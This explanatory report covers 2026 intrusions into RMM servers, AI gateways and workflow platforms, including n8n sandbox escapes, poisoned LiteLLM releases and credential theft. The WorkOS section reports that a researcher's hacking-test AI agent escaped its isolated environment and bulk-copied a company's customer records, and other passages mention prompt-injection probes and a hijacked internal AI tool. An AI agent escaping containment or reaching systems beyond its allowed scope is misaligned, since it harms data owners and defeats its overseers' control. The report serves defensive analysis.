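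The attackers' behaviour was more revealing. They looked for important servers, typically domain controllers, which manage logins across a Windows network. On a compromised computer, they listed the running programs and then disconnected. They moved through several computers in quick succession. Huntress therefore advised MSPs to compare each session with their support tickets, and to investigate any session that involved an important server, took place at an odd hour or came from an unfamiliar network. N-able advised customers to disable the support account inside N-central unless they had an open support case that required it.

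### Access that survives the patch

An intruder with administrator access can set up other ways in before losing that access. N-able reports that the attackers installed tunnel services on managed computers, using Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many legitimate websites and businesses. The computer opens the tunnel through an outgoing connection, which the attackers can then use to get back in. Because the tunnel bypasses N-central, it keeps working after the MSP has patched the server and locked the attackers out of it. Sophos found that intruders had installed additional RMM tools for the same purpose, as they did in the Bomgar attacks in April.

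The attackers also created accounts on N-central and reset the passwords of existing ones. A hotfix corrects the fault that let them skip the login, but they can still log in with those accounts or with any credentials they copied while inside. Beaudet recommends that MSPs who suspect a break-in replace their administrators' passwords and the tokens that connect N-central to other software.

This kind of persistence probably varied between victims. By the afternoon of 3 August, Huntress had not seen the Cloudflare service N-able described on any computer it monitored. But in its September investigation, it found attackers' tunnels and asked Cloudflare to shut them down. Huntress thinks earlier break-ins probably used the same Cloudflare account. If so, closing the account would have cut off the attackers' access to several victims at once.

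N-able told customers who had applied either August hotfix "more than a few days" late to treat their systems as potentially compromised. It told them to review every account and its recent activity, even if its scanning tool found nothing. The tool looks only for known signs of the attack on Windows computers, and customers run it through N-central, which may itself be compromised.

### A poorly monitored server

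N-central runs on a customised version of Linux, which N-able supplies as a self-contained package. Huntress says that these servers often lack endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An MSP can therefore have EDR on every client's laptop but not on the server that controls them.

This may be why N-able first noticed the August attack inside a customer's environment. The company presents the discovery as proof that layered monitoring works. N-able sells the monitoring service involved, but its point is fair because Take Control sessions leave records on the computers they reach, where other security tools can find them.

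The September attackers left less for such tools to find. They worked mainly through N-central's programming interface, so the most useful evidence was in the server's own logs. The server discards old log entries to make room for new ones, and the entries Huntress needed were gone by the time it examined the compromised server.

Huntress could show that the two flaws it had found would explain the break-in, but not that the attackers had used them. CVE-2026-86218, which became public the next day, was another possible explanation, and Huntress could not rule out others. Because logs were missing, nobody could be certain that Hotfix 3 or Hotfix 4 had closed the route the attackers took.

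### Conflicting statements about exploitation

Customers deciding whether to patch on a holiday weekend needed to know whether attackers were already using the flaws, and N-able's answers varied. N-able's *N-central Security Update* (2026) of 5 September said the two flaws in Hotfix 3 were found through responsible disclosure "rather than active exploitation". N-able added that it had no confirmation of any attacks. However, Huntress had found the flaws while investigating a break-in. N-able's wording was defensible, because Huntress could not prove which flaw the attackers had used, but anyone who read only N-able's notice would not have learned about the break-in.

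N-able contradicted itself more plainly about Hotfix 4. It wrote in the public release notes that it had no confirmation of exploitation "in production environments", meaning systems in real use. But an N-able representative wrote in a message to MSPGeek, an online community for MSPs, that attackers had exploited the flaw "in the wild". N-able also reported this exploitation on its incident page and in its blog post of 6 September.

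The confusion also affected official warnings. On 8 September ThaiCERT repeated the more reassuring version from the release notes, but the next day CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in N-Able N-Central* (2026) warned of reported attacks.

N-able explained on 9 September that when it released the hotfix, a researcher had reported a successful exploit in their own production environment, but N-able had no confirmed cases among its customers. That explains some of the difference between a report and a confirmation, but it doesn't excuse the release notes, which left out the report and gave customers a reason to think they could wait until Tuesday. By 9 September, N-able had seen "a handful of successful exploits" against customers.

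### How many victims were there?

N-able described the August victims only as "a limited number of customers". Huntress at first knew of one affected organisation among its customers. By the afternoon of 3 August it had seen attacks on several, but no evidence of "a broad, indiscriminate campaign" among the MSPs it works with.

The attackers' behaviour fits that judgement. They could have sent a script to every computer a server managed, as REvil's affiliate did through Kaseya VSA, but Huntress saw them choose particular machines and open sessions on them. There could still be more victims than these descriptions suggest. Huntress sees only its own customers and partners, and a victim whose logs have rotated may never discover the break-in. When N-able counts an MSP as one customer, it also leaves out the clients whose computers that MSP manages.

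The November attackers seem to have been a more varied group. ThreatRoundup's *N-central's 4EverAble2Shell Drew a Crowd* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Huntback, reports that unrelated attackers tried the flaw on Huntback's decoy servers on most days between 12 November and 2 December. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 18 November. Attacks on decoys show that a flaw is popular with attackers, but not how many MSPs lost control of a real server. The attempts continued for eleven days after N-able's last November hotfix, so the attackers evidently still expected to find servers without it.

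## Have attackers broken into AI agent platforms in the same way?

In 2026 attackers broke into AI gateways, workflow engines and an agent platform, often in ways already seen in attacks on RMM software. They mostly stole keys and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. None of the main cases matches the mass encryption of the Kaseya attack. The closest case was in October, when an attacker used LiteLLM's own agent platform to reach the company's source code and then published a malicious version of its gateway.

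### The three break-ins Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow deployment and a Kestra workflow engine. It did not name the victims or the attackers.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers exploited the LiteLLM gateway's exposed interface. The evidence is consistent with the attackers chaining two known flaws, one in LiteLLM and one in Starlette, a web framework it uses, but Microsoft has not confirmed this. The attackers copied the provider keys, the gateway's master key and the login details for its database. They then logged in to the database and copied its records of models and virtual keys. Issuing virtual keys to teams doesn't protect against this kind of attack, because an intruder in the gateway can also take the real provider keys.

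The attackers also set up the computer to mine cryptocurrency, deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks and added their own login key so they could return.

RAGFlow answers questions from an organisation's documents by finding relevant passages and passing them to a model. It also stores the settings and keys for the model providers that its users choose. Microsoft again has high confidence that the attackers came in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them run code. The attackers probed the server and returned several days later. They then altered RAGFlow to send them a copy of any provider key that someone entered. The altered code loaded each time RAGFlow started, so an administrator who replaced the stolen keys without finding it would have exposed the new ones too.

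The Kestra case looks most like an attack on an RMM server. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers used CVE-2026-49869, which let them skip the login, although in its summary it describes the flaw only as relevant background. The attackers created a workflow and a Kestra worker ran it, much as VSA's endpoint programs had run the Kaseya attackers' job. The worker could control Docker, which runs programs in separate containers on one machine. This let the attackers read the settings of the other containers, where administrators often keep cloud keys and database passwords. They also installed a miner, and a later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage.

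Microsoft concludes that the attackers in all three cases wanted to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the victims' computing power. This overstates the similarity, because Microsoft found no cryptocurrency miner in the RAGFlow case.

Microsoft does not report that any of the three intruders took over a fleet of machines. The Kestra attackers had access to one worker and the containers beside it, but no endpoint programs at other companies that they could command. They also had less need to spread, because a stolen provider key works from anywhere and a thief can use or sell it without touching the victim's network again. The damage then appears on the provider's bill, where security software on the compromised server can't detect it.

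### The poisoned package of March 2026

Developers install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions. Once installed, these searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

The LiteLLM compromise has been traced to Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects run automatically before a release. Akamai, a security and internet infrastructure company, describes reports that a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy on 19 March. This appears to have exposed the credentials of every organisation whose automated builds ran Trivy while the malicious code was in place. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said the company believed its own compromise had started with Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states as fact that Trivy exposed a token and that malicious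 releases followed. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. But PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time.

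PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI ran the server and its two numbers are consistent with each other. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, there would be at most 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched the newest version. LiteLLM told anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

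Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because a company's automated builds may install the same package dozens of times a day. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The number of organisations is plausible, since 119,000 downloads would average roughly 48 for each. The number of pipelines exceeds the number of downloads, which is hard to explain unless many pipelines used copies from somewhere other than PyPI.

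Users who had "pinned" LiteLLM, or set their systems to install one particular version, did not receive the malware. Customers who ran the gateway's official container image were also safe, because the image pins its components. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the latest version.

### Attacks on exposed LiteLLM servers

Attackers also went after LiteLLM servers directly. One flaw exposed the gateway's database, and attackers exploited it within about 36 hours of its disclosure. In June, CISA listed as exploited the chain of flaws that Microsoft suspects was used in its LiteLLM case. The LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, lets a logged-in user run commands on the server through a feature for testing connections to tools. The Starlette flaw can remove the need to log in.

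After the March attack, LiteLLM told people to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one, and it released the clean version 1.83.0 on 30 March. But CVE-2026-42271, which attackers later exploited, affects every version from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. Users who moved to 1.83.0 and stayed there were safe from the March malware but still exposed to this flaw.

PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example three days, so that researchers have time to find malware. It makes an exception for security fixes. The exception matters because attackers started exploiting the database flaw in half of those three days.

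Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, studied such attacks by running honeypots for 90 days. Honeypots are systems set up to attract attackers and record what they do. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports attacks on LiteLLM, on agent-building tools such as Langflow and Flowise, and on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

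Attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to install a miner on the decoys, as someone may have done in Microsoft's case. They also searched LiteLLM's memory for its master key and checked which models each gateway could reach. Some tested another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which could let an outsider use a gateway's connected tools without a valid LiteLLM key. Others tried prompt injection but couldn't see the system's reply, so they watched for an outgoing signal that would show a command had run.

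eSecurity Planet calls the attacks "sustained" but gives no number of attacks, attackers or decoys. Its account is good evidence of what intruders look for in these systems, and says little about how often a real one falls. The interest in master keys and available models does suggest that some attackers understood what a gateway was and had not simply stumbled on another web server to mine with.

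### From an agent platform to a poisoned release

LiteLLM's second compromise of the year began with the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool the company used to run AI agents. The agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains how one unrevoked key to this platform led to a malicious release.

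On 27 May an employee accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October.

The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes. This requires few rights, but the token came from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub did not require a second login factor because the token came from a session that had already passed that check. N-central's probes carry a similar risk because they have domain administrator rights.

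The attacker used the owner's token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers, and looked mainly for keys to AI models. They then changed LiteLLM's release system to fetch the package from a malicious source. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, which might have slowed the attacker down. But the company had relaxed the rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though that would have left more obvious traces.

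The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the infected container images by 14:20. Martin reports that Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but the download figures alone can't show that.

LiteLLM had started signing its container images after March so that users could check where they came from. The signatures did not help in October because LiteLLM's own release pipeline, as it acknowledges, "built, signed and published" the malicious version. SolarWinds customers had faced the same problem with the malicious Orion update.

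About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to. Wiz connects this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's account at the owner's expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

Of the 2026 cases, this one is the most similar to the RMM attacks, because a break-in at one control plane put malware on other organisations' computers. However, the attacker did not send the malware through the agents. The platform was useful to the attacker because it stored a token, and a test server with the same token would have been just as useful.

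### Theft from hosting and workflow services

An attacker broke into Railway, which builds and hosts software for other companies, on 20 and 21 October. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker exploited an unknown flaw in Railway's build servers and obtained a credential meant only for build work. Railway's internal copy of Temporal, a workflow engine, accepted that credential as trusted. Temporal's records of past jobs included customers' secrets, and the attacker read some of them.

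The attacker also copied Railway's own source code, which helped them find more weaknesses. Railway received an alert six and a half hours after the first exploit and took about 26 hours in all to evict the intruder. By then the attacker had decrypted settings from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. That figure covers the whole attack, and Temporal's records account for only part of it. Railway believes the attacker wanted AI provider keys to sell to people who use one company's model to train another.

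Three more companies disclosed breaches around the start of November. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers all three together, though the breaches have less in common than the joint coverage suggests.

Trigger.dev runs background tasks and AI agents for software developers, so it is the only one of the three that is an orchestration platform. On 1 November, its chief technology officer wrote in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) that an attacker had accessed the environment variables of "a subset of organizations". Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often store keys in them. Allam said the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the affected customers, but did not describe the flaw or say how many there were.

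Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that on 30 October Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, told customers to replace every key they had stored with it. Its instruction to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted" was a precaution and doesn't prove the attackers read them all. But customers had already reported unauthorised use of their AI keys, so some keys had probably leaked. By 1 November Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected.

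WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, lost data from an internal sales tool. Its first statement, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework. Four days later, *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the source as a security researcher's AI agent. The researcher had been testing the agent's hacking ability when it escaped its isolated environment and found the tool on the public internet.

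The tool's programming interface accepted a predictable credential that developers had used for testing, and it set no limit on how fast anyone could request records. The agent first got in on 25 October, but WorkOS did not notice until 30 October, after the agent had copied records in bulk. The records included customers' contact details, account histories and summaries of sales and support conversations. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached its production services. An outside forensics firm checked the researcher's story against the logs, but WorkOS has only the researcher's word that all the data is now deleted.

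At WorkOS, AI broke into an ordinary business application. The case is still relevant to credential concentration because the application drew on several sales and support systems, and one weak credential gave access to records from all of them.

Conversations with AI systems are also valuable to attackers. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that attackers who breached the AI provider Fireworks had read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of note-taking and document software. Notion's customers may never have heard of Fireworks, just as a dental practice may not know which RMM product its MSP uses.

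### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's own investigation, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

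The tool was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), says it was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the tool was not the only cause of the loss.

Even so, Binance differs from the other cases because the intruders used its own AI tool against it, as the August attackers on N-central did with Take Control. In the other cases, intruders mainly took what a platform stored or used the computer it ran on.

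### Sorting the cases by route

The RMM attackers used three main routes: a flaw in a customer's server, a poisoned update, and a key stolen from a vendor. The AI cases include all three, but several combine them or fit none exactly.

| Case (2026) | Route of entry | Confirmed or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway, Microsoft | Flaw in the customer's server | Inferred with high confidence; exact flaws likely |
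| RAGFlow, Microsoft | Flaw in the customer's server | Inferred with high confidence; exact flaw unknown |
| Kestra, Microsoft | Flaw in the customer's server | Inferred with high confidence |
| LiteLLM package, March | Stolen publishing token, then a poisoned update | Confirmed by PyPI |
| LiteLLM release, October | Exposed key to an agent platform, then a poisoned update | Confirmed by LiteLLM |
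| Railway | Flaw in the vendor's servers, then a stolen internal credential | Confirmed by Railway |
| Trigger.dev | Probably a flaw in the vendor's service | Inferred from its mention of an exploit |
| Northflank | Unknown | Not disclosed by 1 November |
| WorkOS | Internal tool left on the internet with a weak credential | Confirmed by WorkOS and a forensics firm |
| Binance | Deception of staff and a hijacked internal AI tool | Reported from Binance's investigation |

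The best-documented cases come from companies that published their own mistakes. In its three cases, Microsoft had to use traces on its customers' machines to infer how the attackers got in, though its inferences are strong.

In both LiteLLM compromises, a stolen credential let attackers publish a poisoned update, which then stole more credentials. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it produces usable keys. An attacker who steals publishing tokens from developers' machines can poison another package, even one unrelated to AI.

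The first route changes when the vendor runs the platform, as with Railway and Trigger.dev. The Kaseya attackers had to break into MSPs' servers one at a time, whereas a flaw in a shared hosted service can expose many customers at once, and those customers have no server to patch or take offline. The vendor can fix a hosted service for everyone in one step, as N-able did in August, but any keys the attacker has already copied keep working until each customer replaces them.

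## Why does one flaw in an orchestrator expose so many credentials?

An orchestration platform stores keys to many systems and must be able to read them all. On many platforms, the process that runs users' code can also decrypt those keys, so one flaw in that process can expose them all. Researchers demonstrated this on n8n over the winter of 2025–26. RMM servers and vendors that hold access tokens for their customers have a similar weakness.

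### Why the platform stores keys

The platform keeps a working credential for each system a workflow uses, because the workflow has to log in without a person there to type a password or confirm the login on a phone. A workflow that answers refund requests, for example, may need to open a mailbox at three in the morning.

An orchestrator can't store credentials as safely as a website stores its users' passwords. A website only has to check whether a password is right, so it can keep a scrambled version that nobody can easily turn back into the original. An orchestrator has to present the original credential to another company's system, so it must be able to undo any protection on the stored copy.

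### The limits of encryption

n8n encrypts credentials before saving them to its database, but its workers all hold the encryption key, as do the servers that receive outside triggers. Encryption protects the credentials if a thief copies only the database. It doesn't help against an intruder who can run commands in a process that holds the key, because the intruder can then decrypt the credentials just as n8n does.

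Changing the key regularly doesn't solve this. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* describes an early access version that turns on key rotation by default. After a rotation, n8n encrypts new records with a new key, but older records stay readable with the previous one until someone updates them. Rotation also doesn't change the master key, which all of n8n's servers and workers share.

### Users' code beside the encryption key

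n8n users can put short pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, into the fields of a workflow. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, gives the example of an expression that converts an email address to lower case. The n8n server runs these expressions, and until the summer of 2026 it did so by default without isolating them from the process that held the encryption key. n8n relied instead on a sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to keep the code away from the rest of the server.

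Cohen and Fogel (2026) explain in *Weird Machine Compositors* how n8n's sandbox worked. n8n broke each expression into parts, such as function calls and comparisons, and replaced any name that referred to something outside the sandbox with a harmless substitute. It then made further checks while running the expression.

n8n checked the type of syntax around a name to decide how to replace it. It had rules for 25 of the 72 syntax types in the standard description of JavaScript and left names unchanged inside the other 47. An attacker could use a suitable gap to refer to the real object instead of the substitute and run commands on the server. Those commands could read the encryption key and decrypt every stored credential.

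To use the first escapes, an attacker needed an account that could create or edit workflows, according to n8n's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* (2026). An employee allowed to edit one workflow could therefore obtain credentials for systems they were not allowed to use.

The attack also worked on n8n's own hosted service. Cohen reports that it gave access to internal services, including one that manages secrets, and warns that an attacker might have reached other customers' data. The researchers did not show that they could reach that data, and some of the service's other restrictions still worked.

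### Three months of fixes and escapes

| Date | What the researchers found | n8n's response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | A first escape from the sandbox | A fix on 23 December |
| 24 December 2025 | A second escape, which the fix had missed | Version 2.4.0 in January, with nine security fixes |
| 7 February 2026 | An escape that avoided all nine fixes, and a flaw in public forms | Fixes for both on 25 February |

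n8n's first fix blocked one way of writing a forbidden operation. A day later the researchers achieved the same result with different syntax. The January release was much broader, but Cohen and Fogel say all nine fixes applied to checks made during execution. The February escape used one of the 47 syntax types that n8n had no rule for, so the expression had got out of the sandbox before those checks could stop it.

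Cohen and Fogel found the February escape by using a language model to generate test expressions for the missing types. They estimate that testing all 47 this way takes hours rather than months. Another pair of researchers disclosed an escape flaw in December, and the security company JFrog published two more in January.

Customers received conflicting advice about the December escapes. Cohen told them to upgrade to version 2.4.0 or later, but n8n's advisory gives 2.5.2 as the first fixed version in that series. Anyone who stopped at 2.4.0 may have remained vulnerable.

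### The form that needed no login

An attacker could exploit the flaw in public forms without an account. A business can use n8n to publish a form that anyone can fill in, and the next page might thank the visitor by name. In some forms, n8n processed that message twice. It first inserted the visitor's answer as ordinary text, then searched the finished page for expressions and ran any it found, including any the visitor had typed. A reviewer who examined either step alone would have found nothing wrong.

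Cohen and Fogel begin their study with an attacker who fills in a "Contact Us" form and has every stored credential within minutes. n8n's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026), describes a much narrower risk. The attack worked only if the form's designer had put an unnecessary equals sign at the start of the field, and n8n says a designer who did this by accident would probably notice. Even then, the visitor's expression could read only the data that expressions can access, and taking over the server required a separate sandbox escape. n8n therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical.

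n8n has a reason to play down the risk, but its conditions are specific, and Cohen and Fogel agree that the form flaw and the escapes are separate. An attacker could have combined them until n8n fixed both on 25 February. Probably few businesses had a form that made this possible.

n8n fixed the form flaw by removing the second step, which turned out to be unnecessary.

### How data gains authority

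Cohen and Fogel use the term "trust laundering" for the way data gains authority as it passes through a workflow. In their example, a support request arrives through a public form. One step adds details to it, another formats a reply, and the last sends the reply using the company's stored credentials.

The first step receives text from a stranger. The next step receives it as workflow data, and the final step includes it in a message that the company sends in its own name. The text ends up trusted without anyone having decided to trust it, because the designer of each step relied on an earlier step to check it.

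The support workflow is an illustration, and the form flaw is the study's clearest real example. Trust laundering explains why checking each step separately can miss a problem that appears only when the steps run together. Cohen and Fogel examined only steps with fixed rules and leave open whether adding a language model creates more weaknesses of this kind.

They also tested what an intruder could do after escaping the sandbox. They decrypted the stored credentials and changed the address n8n used for an AI provider, so that n8n's requests went through a server they controlled. That server copied each request, including the provider key, and passed it on to the provider. The workflows kept running normally. As in the RAGFlow break-in, a replacement key would also have gone to the intruder.

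### Where five platforms keep their secrets

Cohen and Fogel compare n8n with four other platforms by how each restricts users' code and how close that code is to the secrets.

| Platform | Main use | Restriction on users' code | Where the secrets are |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Connecting applications and AI agents | Rewrites risky names | Same process |
| Apache Airflow | Scheduling data-processing jobs | Blocks listed operations | Same process |
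| GitHub Actions | Building and testing software | No sandbox | Environment variables |
| Retool | Building internal business tools | Sandbox in the main process | Same process |
| Zapier | Connecting web applications | Separate environment on Amazon's Lambda service | Environment shared within each customer account |

Several of these entries were out of date when the study appeared in September 2026. The study describes n8n as of March, but since version 2.35.0 the server has run expressions in an isolated environment by default, according to n8n's *Expression engine*. Customers can still choose the old engine, which n8n plans to retire.

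The Retool entry describes an arrangement that the company had already abandoned. Retool's *Code Executor Sandbox Escape* explains that some customers who hosted Retool themselves had no separate container for users' code. The code ran in a sandbox on the main Retool server, and someone who escaped the sandbox could reach the encryption key. Retool now calls a separate container "the only secure way" to run such code on the server. According to Retool's *Code executor changes in self-hosted 3.251 and later*, customers need one to run workflows. Cohen and Fogel's statement that no major platform had adopted this kind of separation for expressions is therefore too pessimistic, although Retool's change covers workflow code rather than every expression.

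Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model* describes how, as of version 3, workers no longer receive a login for Airflow's own database. Two other components that run workflow authors' code are less isolated. Workflow authors may also still be able to reach the credentials their code uses for outside systems, because the code needs them to work.

Zapier's separate environment worked, but people in the same organisation shared it. In 2022 a researcher showed that this sharing could give one user control over the whole organisation's code. Zapier then gave each user a separate environment.

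### Can a blocklist sandbox be repaired?

n8n's old sandbox used a blocklist, meaning that it stopped operations known to be dangerous and let the rest through. Cohen and Fogel call this approach "unfixable". Their main argument is that JavaScript keeps gaining new syntax, so the defenders' list is always out of date.

The history supports them. Oracle deprecated the Java SecurityManager, and the maintainers of vm2, a popular JavaScript sandbox, abandoned it in 2023 after repeated escapes. Researchers broke vm2 again when it returned. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* records another escape in n8n's old engine, from July 2026, and Lutra Security's *Expression Sandbox Escape via Shared Builtin Tampering and Code-Printer Injection* (2026) describes one from September.

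The count of 25 types out of 72 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cohen and Fogel rate 31 of the 47 missing types as low risk, and they have confirmed an escape through only one of the 47. They say they have not individually tested the other 46, but elsewhere in the study they say they tested expressions for every missing type. If they did test every type, they confirmed no escape through those 46.

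The escape of 24 December relied on a function call, one of the 25 types n8n already handled, so rules for all 72 types would not have made the sandbox safe. The proportion of types covered is therefore a poor measure of a sandbox's security.

The repeated escapes show that a capable team, which responded to reports within a day or two, could not make this blocklist secure, though they don't prove that every possible blocklist will fail.

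Cohen and Fogel recommend replacing the blocklist with an allowlist, which permits only approved syntax. This would stop new JavaScript features from automatically opening gaps. But allowlists can fail too. In 2025, researchers broke expr-eval, an allowlist tool used in AI applications that Cohen and Fogel include in their comparison.

Langflow is a more recent example. It let people run Python code using only a list of approved imports and built-in functions. IBM's *Python Interpreter Sandbox Bypass Leading to Sensitive Data Exposure* (2026) reports that an attacker could get around those restrictions and read provider keys, database credentials and the key that encrypted Langflow's stored credentials. Keeping those keys in the same process as the code mattered more than the type of list.

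Isolation has a better record so far, though a short one. The September escape from n8n's old engine did not affect the isolated one. The isolated engine had its own flaw in July, but GitLab's *Prototype Pollution via VM Expression Engine Sandbox Escape* (2026) lists the result as denial of service, meaning an attacker could stop n8n from working. That is serious for a business that depends on n8n, but much less serious than losing every credential.

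Even a perfect expression sandbox would have left other ways in. On 25 February n8n announced fixes for four more critical flaws, including escapes from the components that run users' longer JavaScript and Python programs. The evidence therefore supports Cohen and Fogel's practical advice more strongly than their claim of proof. Operators should expect some user code to escape, and moving secrets out of the process limits what escaped code can reach.

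### N-central's backups

RMM servers also store credentials along with what is needed to decrypt them. *N-able N-central* (Hanley, 2025) describes flaws that researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found, which together let someone without an account read files on an N-central server.

One of those files contained a readable login for the server's backup storage. The backups included the N-central database, the file of keys that encrypted its sensitive fields and the password protecting that file. With all three, the researchers could decrypt every stored secret, including domain credentials, private login keys and keys for connected services. An intruder with a client's domain credential might not need N-central's remote control features.

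Hanley says the exposed credentials led to the database in "nearly all deployments", but does not say how many deployments Horizon3.ai examined. The finding shows what an attacker could have done, but Hanley does not report that anyone did it.

The researchers reported the first flaw on 20 August 2025, and N-able released a fix 77 days later, on 5 November. The fix closed this route to the backups by making the old programming interfaces unavailable by default, but any backup already copied would still have contained everything needed to decrypt it.

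The weak point was a running process in n8n and a set of files in N-central, but the encryption failed in both because an intruder who reached the credentials could also reach the key. An operator who separates the key from the credentials on the live server also needs to keep them separate in the backups.

### Tokens held by a vendor

The thefts from users of Drift in August 2025 showed the risk of one vendor holding credentials for hundreds of customers. Drift is an AI chat product from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites and connect it to other services, often Salesforce, where they keep customer records.

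Many of these connections use OAuth tokens. A business approves the connection once, and Drift receives a token that lets it use the business's account without knowing the password. Drift can then update a customer record after a chat even if nobody at the business is logged in. Anyone who steals the token gets the same access.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and they downloaded source code and searched for secrets there. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens for customers' connected applications. By September, as CyberScoop reported, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

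Between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers' main aim was to find more credentials. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A company's Salesforce records, such as support cases, can contain credentials even though Salesforce is not meant to store them. One stolen token could therefore give the attackers access to systems that the customer had never connected to Drift.

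Google's report does not say how many victims there were, but Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In early September, a later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number probably lies between the two, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have gone public.

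At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, two days after publishing its report, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

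The damage to each customer depended on what it had connected to Drift. Sophos used Drift without linking it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). Elastic, a search software company, found that its Salesforce account was unaffected but one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. In Google Workspace, the attackers could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

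The attackers wanted Drift's tokens, as the intruders in the LiteLLM gateway wanted its provider keys, and they did not need to manipulate Drift's chatbot. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all active tokens between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, and Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

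## Is one central platform more dangerous than many separate ones?

Splitting credentials across many separate platforms makes a total loss less likely but a small loss more likely than keeping them all on one platform, and the average loss can be the same either way. Splitting them helps much less when all the platforms share a flaw, and it can raise the average loss if the platforms are badly run. A firm can also set its rules centrally without keeping all its credentials in one place, which answers some of the arguments for a single platform.

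### How to calculate a blast radius

A component's blast radius can be measured with a graph in which every component, including agents, workers, servers and connected services, is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another wherever an attacker who controls the first could read the second's credentials or give it commands. Each node has a value that reflects the harm its loss would cause. A component's blast radius is the sum of the values of all the nodes an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows, counting each node once.

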